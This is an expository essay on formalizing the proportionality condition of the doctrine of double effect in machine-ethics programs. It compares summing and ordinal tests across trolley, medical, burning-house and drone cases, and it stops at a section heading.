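# Testing Proportionality Between Good and Bad Effects in Computational Double-Effect Reasoning

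## What the proportionality condition asks

The doctrine of double effect is the ethical principle that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who used it to justify killing in self-defence because the defender aims to save a life and the attacker's death is not part of that aim. Later writers applied it to bombing in war, pain relief for the dying and surgery in pregnancy. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have also written it into programs that judge whether an agent's action is permissible.

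The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan (1949), in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gave the doctrine four conditions, all of which must hold at once. Here they are in his words, each with a plainer version:

1. "the action in itself from its very object be good or at least indifferent". Leaving its effects aside, the act is not of a wrongful kind.
2. "the good effect and not the evil effect be intended". The agent aims at the good and only foresees the harm.
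3. "the good effect be not produced by means of the evil effect". The harm is not the route to the good. This is the means condition.
4. "there be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect". The good at stake justifies a harm this serious. This is the proportionality condition.

A medical case shows why the doctrine needs the fourth condition, proportionality. Suppose a doctor treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor might intend only to relieve the pain, and the death is not the means of relieving it, so the first three conditions do not rule out the act. But relieving that pain is not a serious enough reason to cause a death, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the act could not be justified merely because the doctor foresaw the death without intending it.

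Mangan's phrase refers to a reason and doesn't mention totals or units. He also warned that the principle as a whole is a guide to prudent judgment, not an "inflexible rule or mathematical formula". Aquinas appears to have been concerned with the proportion between the force a defender uses and the force that defence requires. An act can fail that standard and still save more lives than it takes, as it might if a guard shot a man who was threatening five people when locking a door would have stopped him. Jean-Pierre Gury, the nineteenth-century Jesuit whose textbook Mangan treats as the start of the modern doctrine, required a more serious reason the closer the act is to the harm, the more probable the harm is, and the weaker the agent's right to act.

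Still, summing has some support in reference works. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires a good effect desirable enough to "compensate" for the bad one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people usually take the condition to require a benefit large enough to adequately offset the harm. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, the philosopher Neil Roughley calls this condition uncontroversial and questions the other three. Other critics complain that it is vague. They can both be right, because people can easily agree that a harm needs a good enough reason without saying what "enough" means, but a programmer has to define it.

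### Two cases with the same totals

Philippa Foot introduced the example of a runaway tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it into the now-standard pair of cases. In the first, a trolley is heading for five people who cannot leave the track, and a bystander can throw a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path, which will kill him but save the five. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man.

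Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, score both cases by counting +1 for each person alive at the end and −1 for each person dead. Diverting the trolley and pushing the man each leave five alive and one dead, for a score of 5 − 1 = 4. Doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4 in both cases. A proportionality test that uses only these totals must pass both acts or fail both, so the doctrine would need another condition to distinguish them.

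The means condition distinguishes the two trolley cases, and a program can check it with a counterfactual. Lindner and colleagues remove the harm from the act's effects, rerun the scenario and check whether the agent still reaches the goal. When the trolley is diverted, the five survive even without the death on the side track, so that death is a side effect. When the large man is pushed onto the main track, removing his death from the effects means the trolley hits the five, so his death is a means. In their model the push also breaks the first condition, but only because they assigned pushing itself a negative value. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) made a cleaner comparison in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They simulated both cases with two people to save, a value of −1 for each death and no separate negative value for pushing, so the cases differed only in the means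 condition.

This result depends on how the modeller describes the harm. Lindner and colleagues used a single fact to represent the large man being dead on the track. If we changed their model to use two facts, "he is on the track" and "he is dead", his death would no longer count as a means, because his body stops the trolley whether or not he survives. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it has no agreed solution. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this problem here by removing the man himself from the story, not just his death.

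### What a program receives

Lindner and colleagues represent the state of the switch case with four variables: the one man (alive or dead), the five men (alive or dead), the position of the trolley and the position of the lever. A fact is a statement the program can mark as true or false, such as "the man is dead". The agent can pull the lever or do nothing. At the first step, an event outside the agent's control moves the trolley onto the track the lever selects, and at the second step it kills whoever is there. The program also receives the agent's goal, that the five be alive. From this information, it can work out the outcome of each possible act.

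None of that information is moral. The modeller adds moral information by assigning utilities, which are numbers that represent how good or bad a fact or outcome is, such as −1 for "this person is dead". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that someone has supplied these numbers and note that learning them may be very hard.

A program cannot apply the whole doctrine using utilities alone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The facts and the utilities are the same for both, yet only the system without that intention complies with double effect. So their program also needs information about what the system intends and which acts are forbidden to it.

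### The choices that a computed test must make

Anyone who turns "proportionately grave reason" into a computation has to decide five things that Mangan's wording leaves open: what counts as an effect, what baseline to use, what kind of scale to measure on, how to combine several effects, and how much good is enough.

Whether an act passes a proportionality test can depend on what counts as an effect. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library for moral reasoning in robots and tests it on a case about an overloaded boat. If the crew throws the biggest person overboard, the other three passengers survive; if not, the boat sinks and all four die. The library counts something as an effect of an act only if it would not have happened without the act. The big man's death is therefore not an effect of throwing him into the sea,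 because he would have drowned anyway. The 2019 planning model instead adds up every fact that holds at the end, whatever caused it, so it would count his death. In a variation not found in the paper, if the boat held only one other passenger and the total had to be above zero, the act would pass under the library's rule with a total of 1 but fail under the planning model's rule with 1 − 1 = 0.

Whether the good effects outweigh the bad can also depend on when they occur and how likely they are. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord let the user set the time horizon, the last moment at which effects count. A hypothetical drug that relieves pain today but ruins the liver in ten years could pass with a one-year horizon and fail with a twenty-year one. Their formal version cannot handle uncertainty, so it cannot take account of a one-in-ten risk of death, although Gury considered the probability of harm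 very important.

The baseline is the course of events against which a test measures an act's effects. In the switch case, the outcome of diverting scores 4 and doing nothing scores −4, so diverting is an improvement of 8 over doing nothing. If a designer required a margin of 5, diverting would fail if the test used the score of 4 but pass if it used the improvement of 8. Doing nothing also has to be treated separately. In Lindner and colleagues' library, refraining is an act with no direct consequences, so the double-effect test returns no verdict on a bystander who lets the five die.

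An ordinal scale only ranks items, so that death is worse than a broken leg and a broken leg is worse than a bruise. A cardinal scale also measures how far apart they are, so the step from a broken leg to death might be fifty times the step from a bruise to a broken leg. Adding up good and bad effects requires a cardinal scale. Suppose an act prevents three broken legs and causes one death. If a broken leg counts as −1 and a death as −2, the act's net value is +1, but if a death counts as −50, the net value is −47. Death ranks as worse than a broken leg in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the good outweighs the bad. The 2019 planning model allows any real number as a utility, not just −1, 0 and 1, because its utilitarian test requires degrees of good and bad.

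When there are several effects, a test has to combine them, and they often fall on different people. Aggregation means combining different people's gains and losses into one overall judgement, as when someone counts five rescues and one death as a net gain of four lives. An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's gain or loss is greater than, equal to or less than another's, such as that Ann's loss of a leg is worse than Ben's loss of a finger. Someone can make that comparison and still deny that enough lost fingers would together outweigh a lost leg. Adding utilities across people involves both aggregation and interpersonal comparison. The robot library also contains a principle that doesn't aggregate. It forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Lindner and colleagues find that this principle permits both options in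 the switch case, because each leaves someone dead who would have lived under the other.

The formalizations also differ on how much good is enough. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the benefits must outweigh the harm "by a significant amount", and they set the required margin at 0.5 in their simulations. Both papers from Lindner's group require only a total above zero. The required margin might also depend on how the harm comes about. The philosopher Warren Quinn held that a harm needs more offsetting benefit when the agent deliberately involves the victims to make use of them. Under a rule like that, the proportionality condition could itself separate the push from the diversion, but a program would need information about the victim's role as well as the totals to apply it.

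### What a consequentialist could still reject

Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. If the push and the diversion lead to equally good outcomes, a consequentialist has to judge them alike. Utilitarianism is the consequentialist theory that measures how good an outcome is by summing welfare.

People who automate double effect openly borrow from consequentialist theories. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume a utility function "as in the consequentialist case". *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) restates their version of the doctrine and describes this assumption as roughly in line with a part of all consequentialist theories. Lindner and colleagues call their proportionality clause "a weaker version of utilitarianism". It is weaker because it requires only a positive total, while utilitarianism requires the best total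 available. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) classes the whole principle as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, the approach that judges acts by their own nature or by the agent's intentions and means.

If a program computes the proportionality condition as a sum of utilities, a consequentialist would reject only the doctrine's other three conditions. The push and the two self-driving systems show that those conditions matter. But in many of the hard cases, the agent intends no harm and uses none as a means. The sum alone then determines whether the act is permissible, so the doctrine's verdict rests on the same kind of arithmetic that a utilitarian would use.

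Several views compete to fill the condition in:

- On the summing view, a test adds the utilities of the good and bad effects and requires the total to exceed a fixed number.
- An ordinal test uses only the order of importance of harms and goods.
- With lexical priority, no amount of a lower-ranked good, such as property, outweighs any amount of a higher-ranked one, such as life.
- A threshold test permits harm only if the good exceeds it by a set margin or ratio.
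- On the relevance view, a smaller claim counts against a larger one only if it is serious enough compared with it.
- Some tests try to avoid weighing one person's loss against another's gain at all.
- Some Catholic moralists hold that a proportionate reason is not a comparison of totals, and judge it by other moral norms such as fairness.

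## The view that good and harm should be summed on one scale

Most programs that apply double effect take the summing view and treat the proportionality condition as a net-utility test, which an act passes if its total utility is high enough. This requires a single unit for everything at stake, even things as different as a death and an electricity bill, and the people who write these programs mostly assume they have one. Their formulas look similar, but each adds up a different set of facts, and in some ordinary cases that difference determines the verdict.

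### The formulas

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the most detailed version. In their clause, an act at time t passes if

> Σ (for y from t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) for facts f that the act starts − Σ μ(f, y) for facts f that the act ends ] > γ

Here f is a fact and y is a moment in time. The function μ (mu) gives the utility of a fact at a moment as a real number. One inner sum covers the facts that the act starts, or makes true. The other covers the facts that it ends, and the formula subtracts their utilities, so ending something bad counts as a gain. If a drug ends a pain with a utility of −3, subtracting −3 adds 3 to the total. The outer sum repeats this for every moment from just after the act until the time horizon, H, so a fact that lasts ten moments counts ten times.

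The total must be greater than γ (gamma), the required margin, which the user sets as a fixed positive number, not a ratio. An act fails if the program cannot prove this inequality from its background knowledge.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also require, in words but not in their formula, that the total still exceed γ after the program removes every good effect except the intended one. For example, a landowner might divert a river to water a garden, drowning one person and, by luck, putting out a fire that would have killed ten. The full total is favourable, but the garden alone does not outweigh a death, so the act fails this requirement.

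The rule in the 2019 planning model is much shorter:

> u(sₙ) > 0

A plan is a sequence of actions, sₙ is the state of the world when the plan has finished, and u adds the utilities of all the facts true in that state. The rule has no sum over time, no γ and no subtraction. Lindner and colleagues judge the end of the plan because a step that makes things worse for a while may be necessary for a much better result later. As a result, a harm that is over by the end does not count. A modeller who wants ten years of pain to count after the patient has recovered must add a fact that stays true permanently, such as "the patient has suffered".

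The HERA library for robots, from the same group, restricts the sum to what the act causes:

> u(consₐ) > 0

To find the set consₐ, the program changes act a from true to false, recalculates everything else, and keeps only the consequences that change. In the switch case, these are the one man's death, valued at −1, and the five men's survival, valued at +5. They sum to 4, which matches the planning model's score. The two rules agree here only because the model includes no one besides those six people.

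Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, weight each event by the number of people involved instead of assigning utilities. Their rule forbids an act that causes both a bad event and a good event if the bad event involves more people, so an act passes when the numbers are equal. Companion rules count preventing a bad event as good and preventing a good event as bad. In the switch case, the program compares a crash that kills one person with a prevented crash that would have killed five. It permits the act, but forbids it when the two groups change places.

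This version counts the people in each event but never adds events together, so the verdict depends on how the modeller groups people into events. An act that kills three people in three separate crashes and saves two in a single event passes, because the program compares each death separately with the two people saved. An act that kills two people in one crash and saves five in five separate events fails, because the program compares the two deaths with one person saved at a time. The rule also makes no comparison unless there is a good event, so diverting a trolley from an empty track onto a person would pass.

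A true sum closes these gaps, and Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) use one in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. They multiply the number of people an event affects by a weight for the kind of person and a weight for the value or right at stake. A modeller could weight children above adults, or the right to life above the right to property. The program subtracts the bad products from the good ones, adds up the results for all of an act's consequences, and forbids the act if the total is below zero. An act with a total of exactly zero therefore passes here, but it fails in both versions from Lindner's group and falls short of any γ.

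All of these formulas include fewer factors than the moral tradition they formalize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Cataldo's list of five factors that bear on proportion: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close the two are, how certain the effect is, and how strong the obligation is to prevent the bad act. Utilities represent how bad the effect is, and HERA's causal test covers dependence, but only as a yes or no. The formulas omit the other three, though a programmer could easily multiply each utility by a probability to account for certainty.

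### Newer versions

Summing good and harm has become the standard reading of proportionality in computer science. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey, describes the 2017 systems of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord and of Berreby and colleagues as the ways to implement double effect. It even lists the doctrine under consequentialism.

The latest explicit formula appears to come from Dennis and Fisher's *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), which describes Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. Juno still requires the utilities of the consequences to add up to more than zero. However, its formula adds every consequence that is true once the agent has acted, whereas HERA adds only those that the act causes. This makes Juno's formula closer to the 2019 planning rule than to HERA's.

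Work from 2026 has moved towards other ways of instructing an agent. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a deontological AI agent, with an article on double effect. Under this article, intended harm is impermissible and foreseen harm is "potentially permissible". The article does not sum good and harm or assign them numbers, so any weighing the agent does happens inside the model, without a written rule.

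### Why programmers use a sum

One attraction of this view is that the sum takes little time to compute. Computational complexity theory measures how the time or memory a problem needs grows with the size of the problem. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. A customer who judges each ingredient separately needs one tasting per ingredient. If the taste depends on the combination, the customer may have to try every possible salad to find the best one, and n ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads. With 30 ingredients, that is more than a billion salads, or about 34 years at one per second. Theorists call a problem tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Adding up the facts in a final state is tractable because it takes one step per fact, like tasting each ingredient once.

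Checking a plan against utilitarianism is far harder, because the program has to rule out every better outcome that the agent could have reached. Lindner and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Their proof takes an arbitrary planning puzzle and adds two facts, each worth 1. The agent can make one true immediately, but the other only after solving the puzzle. If the agent stops after the first, checking whether it could have scored 2 requires finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. The same plan passes the net-utility test at once, because 1 is greater than 0.

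The full double-effect test falls in between. Lindner and colleagues show that it is co-NP-complete. For a problem in co-NP, every "no" has short evidence that a program can check quickly, but confirming a "yes" may require searching a huge number of possibilities. The difficulty comes entirely from the means condition, since a program can check everything else, including the sum, in polynomial time.

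Two of their examples show why checking the means condition takes so much computation. Suppose a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, and the goal is to make an object visible. The object stays visible if the program removes only the lamp's light or only the candle's, so it must remove both to detect that lighting the room was a means to the goal. But removing every occurrence of an effect doesn't always work. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends up as it began, and removing both presses gives the same result, whereas removing one does not. The program may therefore have to try every combination of occurrences, and 30 occurrences would give about a billion combinations, as many as in Stenseke's salad bar example.

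These results concern a plan that someone has already supplied, along with its utilities and final state. They don't cover the effort of predicting consequences or choosing the utilities. They also depend on the logic used. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a richer logic, in which no program can settle every question, and they rely on the cases being small. Their switch simulation, which used 39 formulas, took about 0.6 seconds without the act and 1.1 seconds with it.

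Another attraction is that the clause Lindner and colleagues call a weaker form of utilitarianism can permit acts that fall short of the best. Berreby and colleagues make a related distinction between principles that compare an act with its alternatives and principles that judge each act by itself, and they illustrate it with a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments for a disease that is hard to live with. Out of 100 patients:

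| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which has the highest total. Summing alone permits both Beta and Gamma. But 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills, which violates the means condition. The full double-effect test therefore permits only Beta.

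Judging each act by itself also affects how a robot learns. Lindner and colleagues test HERA on a toy problem in which the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is worth +1 or −1, or whether killing three people is worth +3 or −3. It starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Its confidence that an act is permissible is the total probability of the combinations in which the act is permitted. When the robot sees someone praise a cake, its confidence that double effect permits baking rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Its confidence that utilitarianism permits baking stays at 0.5, because a good cake might still be worse than the alternative. The two principles give the same confidence, 0.8 for baking and 0.2 for killing, only after the robot also sees someone condemn a death. This measure leaves out how bad a mistake would be, which a sum of utilities would normally include.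 A 0.2 chance of being wrong counts the same whether the mistake would be a bad cake or three deaths.

Allowing an agent to do less than the best can also permit avoidable harm. Suppose a bystander can divert the trolley to a track with one person on it or to an empty track. Diverting it towards the person still leaves five alive and one dead, for a score of 4, which is above zero. The means condition doesn't rule this out, since the death is a side effect. The 2019 rule therefore doesn't require the bystander to choose the empty track.

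Supporters of the sum can reply that it is only meant to rule out acts that do too little good, while the other conditions supply the constraints. Gamma's failure is a fair example of this arrangement working. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) reports some encouraging results for a similar arrangement, though not for double effect itself. In a simulated search and rescue task with a rule against entering hazardous areas, a utilitarian agent broke the rule more often than any other design. An agent that combined utilities with separate prohibitions never broke it, and rescued more victims than either the utilitarian agent or one that had prohibitions but ignored utility. However, crossing a hazard also took extra time in that experiment, so obeying the rule was often the efficient choice.

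Separate constraints can also give the wrong answer. Dennis and Fisher gave Juno control of a house that was dark and on fire. Having the lights on was worth −1, because it uses electricity, and having the people safe was worth +10. The sum of 9 favoured turning on the lights to evacuate the house. But people needed the light to see their way out, which made a bad fact (the lights being on) a means to a good one. The means condition therefore ruled out the plan, and Juno did not evacuate the house. Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this, and they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, so that the bad part is no longer a means. A program that used only the sum would have got this case right. The means condition applies however small the harm is, so any minor drawback that a modeller gives a negative number can block a rescue that depends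 on it.

### What the act is measured against

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own simulation reveals a difficulty with the baseline. Only deaths have any utility in it, at −1 each, and γ is 0.5. Throwing the switch starts one bad fact, that the person on the side track is dead. It ends no bad facts. The two people on the main track are alive when the agent acts, so the program has no deaths to end. Read literally, the formula gives

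> −1 − 0 = −1

for each moment after the death, and the act fails.

Yet the switch and the push differed only in the means condition, so throwing the switch must have passed the sum. It does pass if the two deaths that the agent averts count as facts that the act ends:

> −1 − (−1 − 1) = +1

That is more than 0.5. But the program can count the two people's deaths as averted only by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the act, and the formula has no term for that. The program may well have made this comparison, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran each scenario with and without the act and mention that these runs helped to compute the sum. Someone who built a system from the printed formula alone would get the opposite verdict.

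The same ambiguity appears in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, which applies the clause and its γ, unchanged, to police who kill a gunman to save four officers. With a value of −1 for each death, the sum would be +3 per moment if averted deaths count and −1 if they don't.

The literal formula fails because it measures change from the moment before the act, when everyone is still alive, so a trolley case can only get worse. The planning model would have the same problem if its baseline were the starting state. Six people alive score 6 and diverting the trolley leaves a score of 4, so the act would count as a loss of 2. A test can identify a rescue only by comparing the act with what happens if the agent does nothing.

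The 2019 rule has the opposite problem, since it has no baseline at all. Consider a hypothetical reversal of the switch case, in which the trolley is heading for one person and the agent diverts it towards five. One person survives and five die, for a score of 1 − 5 = −4, and the act fails as it should. Now add 100 points of good that the act doesn't affect. In this model, that could just be 100 people who are alive somewhere else in town. The score becomes

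> 1 − 5 + 100 = 96

and the act passes. It passes the whole double-effect test, in fact. Moving the lever is neutral, saving the one person is a good goal, and the five deaths are a side effect. It wouldn't even take 100 people. Five onlookers are enough, because −4 + 5 = 1.

Unrelated harm does the reverse. Suppose the agent saves five people at the cost of one while a disaster worth −10 happens elsewhere, whatever the agent does. The score is

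> 5 − 1 − 10 = −6

so the program forbids the rescue because of an event that has nothing to do with it.

Subtracting the score for doing nothing repairs both cases. If the agent does nothing in the first, five people live, one dies and the 100 points remain, for a score of 104. Diverting the trolley is worth 96 − 104 = −8, so it fails. If the agent does nothing in the second, the score is 1 − 5 − 10 = −14. The rescue is worth −6 − (−14) = +8, so it passes. Facts that the action doesn't change appear in both scores and cancel out. Lindner and colleagues already include an empty action in their model, so the program only has to run the scenario once more with the agent doing nothing, which takes polynomial time.

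A modeller could avoid the problem by leaving out everything the act doesn't affect. That works for a trolley case, but it is less practical for a household robot that uses one model of the house for every decision. The modeller also has to work out what the act affects before the program does. Juno's formula has the same weakness. If there were no danger in the house, the people would be safe anyway, and turning on the lights for no reason would still score −1 + 10 = 9. The sum would permit this act, although another clause would forbid it because the agent intends the lights to be on and they have a negative value.

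Berreby and colleagues' published results show a version of this problem. They ran their medical example twice, with two accounts of what is good. When curing counted as good and killing as bad, Alpha, the treatment that kills 20 patients and cures 15, was impermissible under the summing rule. When the doctor cared only about the right to life, it was permissible. On that account, any event that involves people and doesn't violate their right counts as good, so the 65 patients whom the treatment leaves unchanged are added to the total. By these rules Alpha's total is 15 + 65 − 20 = 60. That makes it the best of the three treatments and the only one that act utilitarianism permits.

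A baseline would change that result. If all 100 patients would have lived without treatment, doing nothing scores 100. Alpha is then 40 points worse than doing nothing, and Beta, at 75 − 25 = 50, is 50 points worse, so both fail. The patients who survive either way cancel out, which shows that a score based only on the right to life doesn't count curing a nonfatal disease as a benefit.

HERA needs no separate subtraction, because its causal test already excludes whatever would have happened anyway. In the reversed trolley case, it counts five deaths and one survival, for a total of −4, however many people are alive elsewhere. But the modeller has to give survival a positive value. Lindner and colleagues assign +5 when the five do not die. If they had scored each death at −1 and survival at 0, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did, the ordinary switch case would total −1 + 0 = −1 and fail. Subtracting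 the result of doing nothing is safer here, because the same numbers then give −1 − (−5) = +4.

The table applies four of these rules to the same three hypothetical cases. The first row uses the literal formula, with −1 for each death and 0 for survival, and gives the value per moment. The other rows use +1 for each person alive and −1 for each person dead.

| What the test adds up | Kill one, save five | Kill five, save one, with 100 points of unaffected good | Kill one, save five, beside an unrelated −10 |
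|---|---|---|---|
| Facts started minus facts ended | −1, fails | −5, fails | −1, fails |
| Everything true at the end | 4, passes | 96, passes | −6, fails |
| Only what the act causes | 4, passes | −4, fails | 4, passes |
| The end result minus that of doing nothing | 8, passes | −8, fails | 8, passes |

The methods in the last two rows give the right answer in all three cases, but they share a weakness, which Berreby and colleagues illustrate with an example. Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy was ready to shatter it with another rock if she hadn't. A test that compares the outcome with what would have happened without Suzy's throw finds that she made no difference. If the victim were a person instead of a bottle, the same test would assign zero harm to a killer with a willing substitute, and any small benefit would be enough for the killing to pass the sum. Berreby and colleagues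 avoid this by tracing the chain of events that actually led to the harm, which includes Suzy's throw. For rescues, they still have to consider what would have happened, since a prevented event leaves no chain to trace. Their combination of the two methods looks like the most careful treatment of causes in these systems, although their 2015 rule for weighing the effects is the crudest.

### How long the effects last

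Even with a suitable baseline, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula has a problem, because its total depends on the length of the horizon. In their simulation, the corrected value is +1 per moment once all the deaths have happened or would have happened. Death is permanent, so the formula keeps adding 1 until the horizon. Over 10 such moments the total is 10, and over 1,000 it is 1,000. The total for the same act therefore exceeds a γ of 0.5 after one moment and a γ of 100 after 101.

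A much less attractive act would also pass, such as one that kills 999 people as a side effect of saving 1,000. The difference is again one life, so the value is again +1 per moment, and the act passes a γ of 100 at the same point. With a long enough horizon, passing any fixed γ requires only a lasting difference above zero, which is the requirement that γ was meant to strengthen.

The length of a moment also affects the result. A program that follows a case for one day adds up 24 moments if it works in steps of an hour, and 1,440 if it works in steps of a minute. With a γ of 100, saving one extra life would fail in the first program and pass in the second, although the act, the people and the day are the same. This is because γ is an amount of utility multiplied by time, so a γ of 0.5 does not mean "half a life".

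Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of the clauses on intention and means, which prohibit certain things at every moment up to H, so a longer horizon gives an act more chances to violate them. It is often false of the sum, because any act with a lasting net benefit passes more easily as H grows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also allow an infinite horizon, over which even a tiny permanent benefit has an infinite total that exceeds any γ and outweighs any temporary harm. Suppose an act puts 1,000 people in agony for 100 moments, at −1 each per moment, and afterwards provides a permanent benefit worth 0.01 per moment. The harm totals −100,000, and the benefit offsets it after 10 million moments.

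Short horizons cause a different error. In the simulated layout, the switching point is one position from the nearer person on the main track, two from the other, and three from the person on the side track. If the agent diverts the trolley, a horizon long enough for it to travel two positions but not three would include both rescues but not the death.

Several repairs are possible, and each suits some harms better than others. The program could divide the total by the number of moments, so that the trolley case scores about +1 and a γ of 0.5 keeps its meaning. But the contribution of a short period of agony would then shrink towards zero over a long horizon. The program could instead count each death once, by using a fact that is true for a single moment, such as "this person is being killed". The trolley case would then score 2 − 1 = 1 under any horizon that included all the deaths. This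 suits deaths but not chronic pain, which is bad in large part because of how long it lasts.

The existing formula also allows discounting, because μ depends on the moment as well as the fact. If each moment counted 10% less than the one before, a permanent difference of +1 would never total more than 10, and a γ of 5 or 8 would be a real requirement. The modeller would then have to defend the claim that a death matters less the later it comes. The 2019 rule and HERA avoid these problems by counting each fact once, but they therefore treat a day of pain the same as a decade of it unless the modeller assigns the two different numbers.

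## The view that harms and goods should be ranked, not measured

Adding up utilities requires saying how many times worse a death is than a broken leg, which few people could do. An ordinal test needs only a ranking of harms and goods and a rule for using that ranking to judge an act with several effects, though most of the difficulties lie in the rule.

### A relation between single facts

In 2016, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier published an ordinal version of the proportionality condition, which ranks harms and goods instead of measuring them, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*. They revised it in *Embedded ethics* (2018). They criticized Berreby and colleagues' program for judging proportion only by the number of lives saved, because many dilemmas set human lives against something else, such as military equipment. A program can count the people and price the equipment,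 but it has no way to convert one quantity into the other. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that a purely numerical approach does not suit these cases.

This view replaces utilities with a relation between two facts. A harm is proportional to a good if it is less important than the good or close to it in importance. The relation is reflexive, so every fact is proportional to itself. For example, the most equivalent response to a slap is another slap. The relation is also transitive, so if offending someone is proportional to hitting them, and hitting them is proportional to killing them, then offending them is proportional to killing them. But it is not symmetric. Hitting an attacker who is trying to kill you can be proportionate, while trying to kill someone who has hit you is not.

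The words "close to" are hard to reconcile with transitivity. If each of ten injuries is slightly worse than the one before, and therefore close to it in importance, then the tenth is proportional to the ninth, the ninth to the eighth, and so on. Transitivity then makes the worst injury proportional to the mildest. A modeller can avoid this by sorting facts into levels and treating two facts as close only if they share a level. The hypothetical cases below use three levels: bruises, broken legs and deaths.

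Bonnemains and colleagues do not explain how a program would obtain the ranking. They say the ranking depends on context, common sense and personal convictions, and that nobody can fix it once and for all. Someone therefore still has to make the moral judgements in advance, even though an ordinal test needs less information than a sum.

### Two rules for several effects

Most acts have more than one good or bad effect, so the relation has to extend from single facts to sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two ways of doing this:

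> EachForOne: every harm is proportional to at least one of the goods.
>
> OneForEach: every good has at least one harm that is proportional to it.

In 2016 they called EachForOne the "democratic" criterion and OneForEach the "elitist" one. They illustrated both with a boy, Sam, who wants a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He considers the guilt proportional to having the candy, but not the punishment. EachForOne rejects the theft because the punishment is not proportional to any good. OneForEach accepts it because the candy is the only good and the guilt is proportional to it. If Sam buys the candy instead, he loses his money but the seller adds a free lollipop, and both criteria accept the purchase.

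Sam could also kill the seller. Both rules reject this, but only because he would go to jail and never have candy again. The seller's death is not listed as a harm, because Bonnemains and colleagues define a negative fact as one undesirable for the agent. A modeller who wants the test to protect other people has to make sure the agent counts harm to them as undesirable.

If the ranking covers every pair of facts, each rule reduces to comparing one good with one harm. EachForOne passes an act when its most important good ranks at least as high as its most important harm. OneForEach applies the same test to the least important good and the least important harm.

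### The drone dilemma

The verdict in the 2018 paper's main example depends on which rule is used. An allied drone is sent to destroy an automated missile launcher programmed to attack an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher able to attack the factory. Or it can destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

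Bonnemains and colleagues stipulate the ranks. Losing the drone, failing the mission and endangering the factory are each proportional to keeping the civilians safe. Harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory safe, but not to keeping the drone intact.

| Decision | Harms | Goods | EachForOne | OneForEach | Means condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Drone destroyed, mission failed, factory threatened | Civilians safe | Passes | Passes | Fails |
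| Pursue the goal | Civilians harmed | Drone intact, mission completed, factory safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Pursuing the goal passes EachForOne because the safe factory alone matches the harm to the civilians. It fails OneForEach because the intact drone is also a good, and none of the harms is minor enough to be proportional to it. Blocking the missile passes both rules but violates the means condition, because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Double effect therefore permits only the option that harms people under EachForOne, and neither option under OneForEach.

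Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about the ban on self-sacrifice and suggest that people might expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. The means condition is at fault there, and it also stopped Juno from turning on the lights in a burning house. The verdict on pursuing the goal, though, depends on the factory's stipulated rank. The example gives neither the number of civilians nor the value of the factory, so readers cannot check that rank. The rank also fits poorly with another part of the paper, which places human beings above goods as whole fields of value.

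### Why EachForOne ignores numbers

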